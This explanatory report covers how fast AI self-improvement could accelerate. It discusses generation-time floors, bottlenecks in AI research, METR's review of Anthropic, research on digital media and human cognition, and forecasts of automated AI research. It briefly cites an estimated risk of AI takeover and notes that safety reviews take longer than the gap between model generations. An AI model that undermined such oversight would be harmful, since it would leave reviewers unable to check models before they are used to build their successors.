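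The generation time is separate from the strength of the feedback loop, which Cunningham and colleagues define by how much a gain in one model's capabilities adds to those of the next generation. If each generation's gain is 1.2 times the previous one, the total gain after ten generations is about 26 times the first. Reaching that total takes five years if each generation lasts six months, and ten months if each lasts one month. In Burtsev's model too, the delay determines how soon people can see that a loop has begun to amplify itself.

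### Why improvement in rounds rarely reaches infinity

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion use continuous equations, in which every gain immediately speeds up the next. For example, if capability starts at 2 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square, it reaches infinity after six months.

Now suppose that improvement comes in yearly rounds, and that each AI system builds a successor whose capability is higher by the square of its own:

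next capability = A + A²

Starting again from 2, capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after four years. This growth is extremely fast, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of rounds can be completed by any date and each adds a finite amount.

To reach infinity by a definite date, AI developers would have to complete infinitely many rounds before it. Ord proves that this kind of growth requires two things, and that together they are enough:

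1. The generation times add up to a finite total, however many rounds there are.
2. The improvements add up to more than any limit.

Generation times that shrink towards zero can still add up to an infinite total. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 generations fit into ten years, but no finite period is long enough for infinitely many. If the times shrink slightly faster, so that generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many generations fit into about 101 years.

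If generation times shrink too slowly, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. In one of Ord's examples, the times shrink as 1/n and every round multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability soon becomes too large to write down, but it stays finite. In another, the times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and round n adds only 1/n to capability. Capability does reach infinity in this case, but after 50 years it has grown by only about 69 units. Knowing whether growth is heading for infinity therefore doesn't help much in judging how dangerous it is in the meantime.

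### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple way that computer speed could grow to infinity in a finite time. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes them faster. Each doubling also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years.

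The last column of the table adds a floor, by assuming that no doubling can take less than three months. The figure is invented.

| Years elapsed | Speed if doublings always take 2 years | Speed if each takes half as long as the last | The same, with a 3-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
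| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

With the floor, computers are 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then grows 16-fold each year. Their speed never becomes infinite, but progress that used to take two years now takes three months, which is an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

Ord presents the example as instructive rather than realistic, because chip research keeps getting harder and manufacturers need time to produce faster chips. He also expects every kind of generation time to reach a minimum eventually, though he does not estimate that minimum.

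### What sets the floor

Ord notes that the loops through which AI developers can improve their systems differ greatly in length. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on chips can take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves, because there is a limit to how much a scaffold can improve the performance of an unchanged model.

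AI companies do not routinely publish how long each stage of development takes. Chan and colleagues wrote in their September paper that training runs can last three months or more. According to METR's more recent assessment of Anthropic, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three successive internal models finished training in 2026, the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October.

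The models therefore finished roughly one or two months apart, but this was probably not the generation time. A family can have children two years apart while its generations are 30 years apart, and AI models can overlap in the same way. Anthropic built the three models over about six months, so it may have made many of the decisions about the last one before it could use the first. To find the generation time, outsiders would need to know when each model began contributing to research and which later models benefited.

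AI can shorten some steps much more than others:

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | Reading earlier results, choosing a test, writing its code | Very little, if AI's research judgement becomes good enough |
| Running experiments | Stopping weak ones early, using smaller models | Chip time, and tests that depend on earlier results |
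| Pretraining | Finding more efficient algorithms and faster code | A long chain of adjustments, each starting from the last |
| Reinforcement learning | Creating practice tasks, checking answers | The model's attempts at each task |
| Debugging | Finding and fixing faults | Repeating work that a fault has spoiled |
| Safety testing | Running tests, searching the results | Observing long tasks, outside review |
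| Gathering data from the world | Building simulations | Waiting for real outcomes |
| Deployment | Preparing and checking the software | Decisions by customers and regulators |

AI may already be speeding up some parts of AI research more than others. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally for improving software, the researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Discoveries have also been getting harder, so she puts the current speed-up at perhaps tenfold. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported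 in informal polls, although METR considered those polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

The effect of speeding up researchers' work further depends on how that work combines with machine time. Suppose the two alternate without overlapping. If making the work ten times as fast doubled the overall pace, the work must originally have taken about 56 per cent of each round. Even infinitely fast researchers could then raise the pace to only 2.25 times its original level. In Cotra's model, faster researchers also get more out of the same computing power. If software supplies half of all progress, work that was 100 times as fast would raise the pace to about 5.5 times its original level, before allowing for harder discoveries. An explosion is much more likely if Cotra's assumption holds, but a doubled pace is consistent with both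 assumptions.

#### Training

A company chooses how long to pretrain a model. If its algorithms improve, it can use the added efficiency to make the next model better or to finish it sooner, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Suppose the last model took three months to train, and better algorithms have since made training eight times as efficient. The company could reproduce that model in about 11 days. It could also train a new one for three months, which would be like having eight times as much computing power as before, or for six and a half weeks, which would be like having four times as much.

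In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the successful attempts. If each task took a day and each batch of attempts built on the lessons of the last, 60 batches would take 60 days, no matter how many copies of the model practised at once. This stage of training could take longer as developers move to longer tasks, unless the models also learn to work faster. Testing is slow for the same reason. To find out whether a model does well on a two-week project, developers have to wait for it to finish the project.

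#### Slow or unclear results

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by having models practise in simulations. Transformer compares these to video games in which a model can try an action, see the result and start again, potentially billions of times. The simulations work best where a computer can check the answer.

A task is harder to simulate if nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like. An AI system learning to plan five-year research programmes by running them one after another would see only two results in a decade. It could run many programmes in parallel and study old ones, but it would still have to wait five years to see how a new strategy turned out. Ord suggests that performance may level off in fields without a reliable way to score answers. If so, even unlimited computing efficiency would not make AI better than people at everything.

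This would prevent an explosion only if AI research depends on such tasks. Companies might also find ways around them. According to Technologik's essay, India's pharmaceutical industry avoided expensive Western research in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs, though this took years of trial and negotiation with regulators. AI companies could probably do it faster, because they would have fewer outsiders to persuade when changing their own research methods.

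#### Safety testing and deployment

Thorough testing by outsiders already takes longer than the gap between Anthropic's models. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks assessing the company's claims about the models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By 5 November, when METR published the review, 16 weeks had passed and Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

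Safety reviews of this kind do not currently set a minimum time between AI generations, because the company keeps developing models while they take place. They would if the company had to wait for the result before using a model to build its successor. Companies and governments can largely choose how long safety testing takes, unlike the other steps.

A company can use a model internally before releasing it, so the loop doesn't require public release either. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 reported that progress had sped up 1.7-fold. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Public release still helps developers see where a model fails in ordinary use.

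Google may also be taking less time to build each new generation of models. According to the newsletter post *2027*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. This is a second-hand account of a company's own claim, and the post gives no figures.

### The phases of an explosion

If generation times have a floor, and each round improves capability by a constant proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

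1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at regular intervals.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and the rounds become shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The rounds are as short as they can be. Capability again doubles at regular intervals, but much shorter ones.
4. **Plateau.** Further gains become smaller as capability approaches a ceiling.

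In the example with the three-month floor, growth accelerates for three and a half years and then becomes exponential at machine speed. But this third phase assumes that each round brings the same proportional gain. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter. If discoveries became harder quickly enough, the gains might shrink well before generation times approached their floor, and Ord's argument gives no reason to expect otherwise. Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

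Growth could stop at any of several ceilings:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Resources.** The best possible AI system would still be limited by the matter and energy within reach. For a long time, that means one solar system.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
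- **The type of algorithm.** Similarly, the best neural network may fall far short of some other design.
- **Training data.** Much useful knowledge has never been written down, so a very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills.
- **The starting point.** The first AI system in the sequence may have weaknesses that stop its successors from getting as far as any of the other limits.

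Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, and that two explosions might end at different levels. Writers on the subject sometimes assume that improvement would stop only at those limits, and so imagine an almost perfectly rational machine at the end. AI systems might become so large and complicated that improving them becomes impossible, even though better designs exist. The standard economic equations cannot represent this kind of halt, because economists chose a mathematical form in which diminishing returns can slow progress indefinitely but never stop it.

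### Why a floor is little protection

A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expected, but it may still allow progress far faster than companies or governments can handle. If a generation now takes six months and AI reduces this to one month, with the same gain each time, each year would bring six years of progress at the current pace. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast without changing the shape of its growth. Society would then face a decade of AI progress every year.

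Shorter rounds would also leave less time to check each model. If each generation took one month, a company would have built nearly four more by the time outsiders finished a 16-week review.

Long generation times can also be dangerous if capability jumps too far between generations. In the example where capability rose from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, every round took a year, but each jump was far larger than the last. Ord warns that large jumps would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by AI systems of intermediate ability. A long wait between models helps only if people use it to prepare, and they can't easily prepare for a system that is very different from anything they have seen.

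### What rising growth rates can show

Ord shows that accelerating growth need not make AI capability infinite within a finite time. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points. Capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and 80 million times after two, but it would still be finite at every later date.

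A falling doubling time does not prove that growth will reach infinity in a finite time. In the example with yearly rounds, the average doubling time falls from 7.6 months in the first year to 1.1 months in the fourth, because each round brings a larger gain. But every generation still takes a year, so that cannot happen.

Growth rates also rise for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies started to rely more on reinforcement learning. A new method can raise the growth rate once without raising it again. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered why Claude Mythos Preview had done better on coding tests than the trend predicted. The result could have been chance, or Anthropic could have trained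 an unusually large model, getting gains early that it could not keep repeating.

METR was confident that no such jump explained Anthropic's doubled pace. But according to Infobae, it warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Even if AI caused the whole increase, a doubling would fit the early part of Ord's acceleration phase, whether that phase was about to end or would continue for years.

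The choice of measure can also be misleading. An AI system that makes a mistake once every 100 steps works for an average of 100 steps before failing. If its error rate falls to zero, that number becomes infinite, although its accuracy has risen only from 99 to 100 per cent. Ord says METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

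Measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on what happens at every later level of capability. An elasticity above one is evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but the elasticity could later fall below one. Ord therefore suggests also tracking how the elasticity changes and how much further generation times can fall. He proposes that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Unlike capability scores alone, these reports would show whether generations were still getting shorter, though they would not reveal the minimum generation time.

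## What digital media and AI tools do to human thinking, and whether that shifts the date

Most estimates of how fast AI will improve assume that human researchers' abilities stay the same from year to year. Some writers think phones, search engines and AI assistants are making people worse at thinking, while others expect such tools to make people far more capable. Either change could affect when an intelligence explosion happens.

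| Change in people | Likely effect on timing |
|---|---|
| The human standard falls | AI matches people sooner, without being any better |
| AI researchers become less able | Later, while people still do much of the research |
| People judge AI's work less well | Later, if they choose bad projects or miss serious errors |
| Tools make people more capable | Sooner |

If people became worse at thinking, this would mostly affect measurements of AI. METR, for example, bases an AI system's time horizon on how long tasks take skilled people. If people became 10 per cent slower, the same system's horizon would look 10 per cent longer. With the horizon doubling every four months, AI would appear to reach any given milestone about 17 days early. Companies might also replace researchers sooner if those researchers were worse, but the AI systems replacing them would be no better at research.

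### Carr and Lanier

The American writer Nicholas Carr made the best-known case that the internet weakens thinking, in his essay *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008) and his book *The Shallows* (2010). He argues that the brain adapts to whatever it does most, so reading books trains people to follow one line of thought for a long time, while using the web trains them to skim and switch. He also argues that a search engine can't replace memory, because people think by connecting things they already know, and someone who leaves the facts on a computer has less to think with. In *The Glass Cage* (2014), he extended the argument to automation, using the example of pilots whose flying skills fade because the autopilot does most of the flying.

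Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, is more concerned with how people judge machines. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he discusses Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. If the machine passes, it may have become intelligent, or the judge may have lowered their standard for what counts as a person. Lanier thinks people lower their standards all the time to make software seem clever, for instance when teachers teach to a standardised test.

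Lanier's argument is a good reason to distrust claims that AI has matched people when the only evidence is that it impresses them. It has less force against an intelligence explosion, because a training run can become twice as efficient regardless of anyone's idea of a person. Carr's argument matters more for timing because, if he is right, the people who design AI systems could be getting worse at it.

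### Test scores and adult skills

*The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect. It also cites a review that found a reversal in seven European countries.

The best evidence on the reversal comes from Norway, where the army tests young men for conscription. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bratsberg and Rogeberg analysed the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. The average rose until the men born in about 1975 and then fell by about three points. They found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers with the same parents, so genetic differences between families cannot explain the decline. Something in the environment must have caused it, but their analysis does not identify what.

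Phones and social media cannot have started the decline. Men born just after 1975 took the test in the mid-1990s, before most homes had the internet and more than ten years before the first iPhone. Older media, such as television and computer games, remain possible causes.

The tests may also have become a worse measure of ability. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports a sharp decline in Norwegian arithmetic and vocabulary scores. One explanation is that young men used digital tools for calculations and the vocabulary test had become outdated. Someone who no longer does arithmetic in their head might score worse but reason just as well. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018, even though people there also used phones.

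The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. Over roughly a decade, literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, which are among the most digital societies in the world. It stagnated or declined in most of the other countries that had taken part before. Numeracy results were somewhat better. The survey cannot show that digital media caused these changes, because populations also aged and migration changed who took the test.

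A small fall in average IQ could greatly reduce the number of very high scorers, the group AI companies recruit from. If a whole population's scores fell by three points with the same spread, the share of people above 145 would fall by about half, from 0.135 to 0.069 per cent. It is unclear whether this has happened, because averages do not show what has changed at the top. Even if it has, the effect on the companies may be small, because they recruit from all over the world and employ only a few thousand researchers.

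### Memory, attention and ageing

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested part of Carr's argument in *Google Effects on Memory*, published in *Science* in 2011. In one of their four experiments, people typed facts into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the facts remembered fewer than those who believed it would erase them. In another, people remembered which folder held a fact better than they remembered the fact itself.

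Later attempts to repeat the work had mixed results. In 2018, a large replication project failed to reproduce a different experiment from the paper, in which difficult questions seemed to make people think of computers. In 2021, James Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well, but only when they trusted the computer to save it. These experiments concern memory of particular facts over a short period, so they do not show that search engines damage memory in general. It can also be sensible not to memorise something that is easy to look up.

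There is more evidence on short videos such as those on TikTok. Nguyen, Walters and colleagues combined 71 studies of 98,299 people in *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025). Heavier users of short videos scored worse on cognitive measures overall (a correlation of −0.34), on attention (−0.38) and on inhibitory control, the ability to resist an impulse (−0.41). The overall correlation means that differences in video use statistically account for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. This does not show that the videos caused the lower scores, and many of the studies measured people only once, according to esanum's *TikTok and Co*.

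The videos might weaken self-control, but people with weak self-control might also find it harder to stop watching. Silicon Canals reports that viewing time had only a weak link to cognition, while measures of compulsive use had a much stronger one. This fits the second explanation, because a questionnaire about being unable to stop is already partly a measure of self-control. The analysis found no link with reasoning, although few of the studies had examined it (Reason, 2025). So far, the evidence concerns the ability to concentrate more than the ability to solve a hard problem while concentrating.

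Among older people, the correlation is reversed. In 2025, Jared Benge and Michael Scullin reviewed 136 papers on adults over 50 and combined the results of 57 of them, covering 411,430 people. According to *Pandora's box*, people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment and declined more slowly, even after the researchers allowed for differences in health, income and education. The odds of impairment were 58 per cent lower among users. *The Living Lab Concept* describes one possible explanation, the "technological reserve" hypothesis, that using digital technology helps to preserve thinking, for instance because it is mentally demanding.

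The cause could again run in the opposite direction, since people whose memory is failing may give up their computers. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, an American study, found that people who stopped shopping online lost memory faster than others, which could be either a cause or a result of their stopping. The review still weighs against Carr, because it found no sign that decades of digital technology had harmed the average older user. But dementia in old age has little to do with how well younger researchers design experiments.

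### Writing and coding with AI

AI assistants may affect thinking more than search engines do because they can do the thinking as well as find the facts. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used EEG to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third had no help. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants from the ChatGPT and unaided groups swapped conditions. Those who now wrote without ChatGPT still showed weaker connectivity, and the researchers suggested that they had built up a "cognitive debt".

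Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* why this conclusion is premature. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a moderate effect reliably. Some comparisons of essay topics used only two to four essays per group. The preprint also counts statistically significant connections, when the size of each difference would have been more informative. Weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. People who used a search engine were as able to quote their essays as people who had no help, which counts against the idea that relying on any outside tool creates a cognitive debt.

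A stronger experiment tested programmers, whose work is closer to AI research. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library new to all of them. A randomly chosen half got an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (the paper reports 17 per cent). The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation, and one that large would arise by chance about once in 100 experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing to the assistant.

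The average hides large differences between ways of using it:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it increasingly | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
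| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway. But access to AI was randomly assigned, so the study does show that it reduced learning on average in this setting. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer agents, which need fewer instructions and so give people less reason to think about the task, but they did not test this. The quiz also came straight after the two short tasks, so it cannot show whether using AI throughout a career makes people worse programmers.

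Some evidence suggests longer-lasting effects. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a teaching program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Other changes in the same years could have contributed. The tool's design also matters. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people learned about half a standard deviation more from an AI system built for teaching than from an ordinary assistant, though the margin of error was wide (0.10 to 1.05).

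These findings matter for AI research because companies increasingly need people to check what AI has written. Shen and Tamkin warn that supervising more capable systems becomes harder if people understand code less well. A whole team can also lose its understanding of a system, which the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls "cognitive debt", according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Such a team could keep releasing code for months before a fault appeared that nobody knew how to fix.

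### Whether AI could erode shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model how such losses could spread through a society in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient. People study a case mainly to get that case right, but doing so also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares.

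AI then starts to give accurate advice about each case. People sensibly put in less effort, and their decisions may improve at first. But they also add less to general knowledge, which becomes outdated as the world changes. With less general knowledge, studying a case is less useful, so people make even less effort. The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + new learning) + rate of change

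Suppose the rate of change is 0.1. A knowledge stock of 5 then stays constant if people add 5 units of learning each period. If they add only 2.5 from then on, the stock settles at about 3.9. So a fall in effort causes a collapse only if the loss of knowledge makes people cut their effort further.

Whether general knowledge collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people increase their effort when the reward for it rises by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. When general knowledge is scarce, halving the stock reduces the learning needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 6, people cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little to stop the stock shrinking towards zero. If it is 2, they only halve their effort, and the stock recovers. Above the critical value, sufficiently accurate AI leads to collapse however much knowledge a society starts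 with. Below it, better AI still reduces general knowledge in the long run, but a society can always recover from a shortage.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which their result depends, and that their model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. It does cite a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline is consistent with the model, but some of the missing questions may have been routine and added little to what programmers knew. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that the generations in the model do not overlap, so older people cannot teach younger ones.

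The model describes society in general, so applying it to AI research is an inference. A researcher who has an agent repair a failed training run may never learn why it failed, and so can't warn others. But much AI research produces results that a computer can check, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge in fields like that. In an extension of the model that allows for this, general knowledge falls but never reaches zero. Knowledge collapse could therefore delay an explosion substantially only if people remained essential to research for a long time, because human learning would no longer limit the pace once AI could do all of the research.

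### Intelligence amplification

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that computers could also lead to superhuman intelligence by improving human thinking. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it might be easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, because it starts with a mind that already works. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good computer could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

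AI tools can amplify people's work without making them better at thinking on their own. Shen and Tamkin cite research on consultants with no technical training, who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The researchers compared AI to an exoskeleton. That kind of help is enough to speed up AI research as long as AI researchers keep using the tools. If AI doubles what a researcher produces, and relying on it makes their own work 5 per cent worse, they still produce 1.9 times as much as before.

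This comparison is less reassuring when AI fails. An engineer who can no longer find errors unaided could lose a great deal when AI misses one, even if they lose little the rest of the time. The technical workers METR surveyed put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Even so, a 40 per cent gain, the low end of that range, would far outweigh a 5 per cent loss.

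### How much the date could move

Vinge linked human thinking to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and Shen and Tamkin linked it to the supervision of AI. None of the research on phones, search engines, test scores or essays estimates an effect on the date of an intelligence explosion. The following calculation illustrates how large such an effect might be.

Suppose every AI researcher suddenly became 5 per cent less effective. If human labour accounts for a third of research, and computing power and other inputs for the rest, total research effort would fall by about 1.7 per cent, because the cube root of 0.95 is 0.983. The delay is the time effort takes to return to its previous level. That is about six days if effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate for AI, and about five months if it grows by 4 per cent a year, close to the long-run rate for research in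 the whole American economy.

| Change in researchers' effectiveness | Change in research effort | Shift if effort triples yearly | Shift if effort grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% | −1.7% | 6 days later | 5 months later |
| Falls by 20% | −7.2% | 25 days later | 1.9 years later |
| Doubles | +26% | 2.5 months sooner | 5.9 years sooner |

The 5 per cent figure is invented, because nobody has measured such a loss among AI researchers. The labour share is also uncertain. If other inputs could not replace human work at all, research effort would fall by the full 5 per cent, and the delay would be 17 days or 16 months. A gradual decline would matter more than a sudden one if progress were slow. If research effort would otherwise grow by 4 per cent a year, but researchers became 1 per cent less effective each year, a 20-year wait would become nearly 22 years.

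The calculation's greatest weakness is probably that it treats worse thinking as less work. A company that spends three months training a model on a bad idea loses far more than six days, even if everyone involved worked at full speed. Such mistakes could matter more as AI takes over routine work and people are left with the decisions about what to train. But one company's mistake need not delay an explosion if a competitor chooses better.

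## Forecasts of the date, and what deliberate slowdowns would change

Recent forecasts of "the date" range from early 2027 to 2050. Much of this spread comes from forecasters predicting different events, and few of them are predicting an intelligence explosion itself.

The AI Futures Project defines some of its milestones by what a company would give up. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly say a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Their most demanding milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks.

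Clark's event is a leading model training its own successor without human help. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI", which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events), asked about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has separate questions for weaker and stronger kinds of general AI. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029.

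| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 | None stated |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
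| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model trains its successor | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| METR pilot, 2025 | AI progress three times as fast | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
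| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | General AI, as defined above | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It arrives before 2100 |

The event in METR's question is the closest to an explosion as defined here, although a threefold speed-up is at the slow end because a year of progress would still take four months. Participants also answered the question long before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

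The forecast in the last row assumes that general AI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for that was 80 per cent. If half of that probability falls before 2050, they give general AI only about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by then.

Some widely shared forecasts are about other events. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). His forecast is about what AI would do with its abilities, so it could be wrong even if AI automated research on schedule.

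### How one group's date moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast twice in 19 months, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. In April 2025, it expected an explosion in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had moved from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

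The main reason for the last change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
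| Extend the rise in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use only runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date becomes later if the model must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The methods share much of their evidence, so their similar dates are weaker confirmation than independent estimates would be. Most use Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates, so if the company's recent progress was unusual, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason.

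The group also relies heavily on METR's estimate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Suppose that 4 per cent was right, and that a report like METR's was ten times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. The chance that it was real would then be only about 29 per cent. Lifland and colleagues would answer that their old model was wrong, and they may be right, but they have not yet established why it was wrong. They published the post quickly because of the urgency and said it might contain errors.

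Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have revised their forecasts sooner and by less. He puts the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

### What 25 researchers told interviewers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The 14 main questions covered how AI would change AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, whether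 companies would release the systems involved, and what governments should do.

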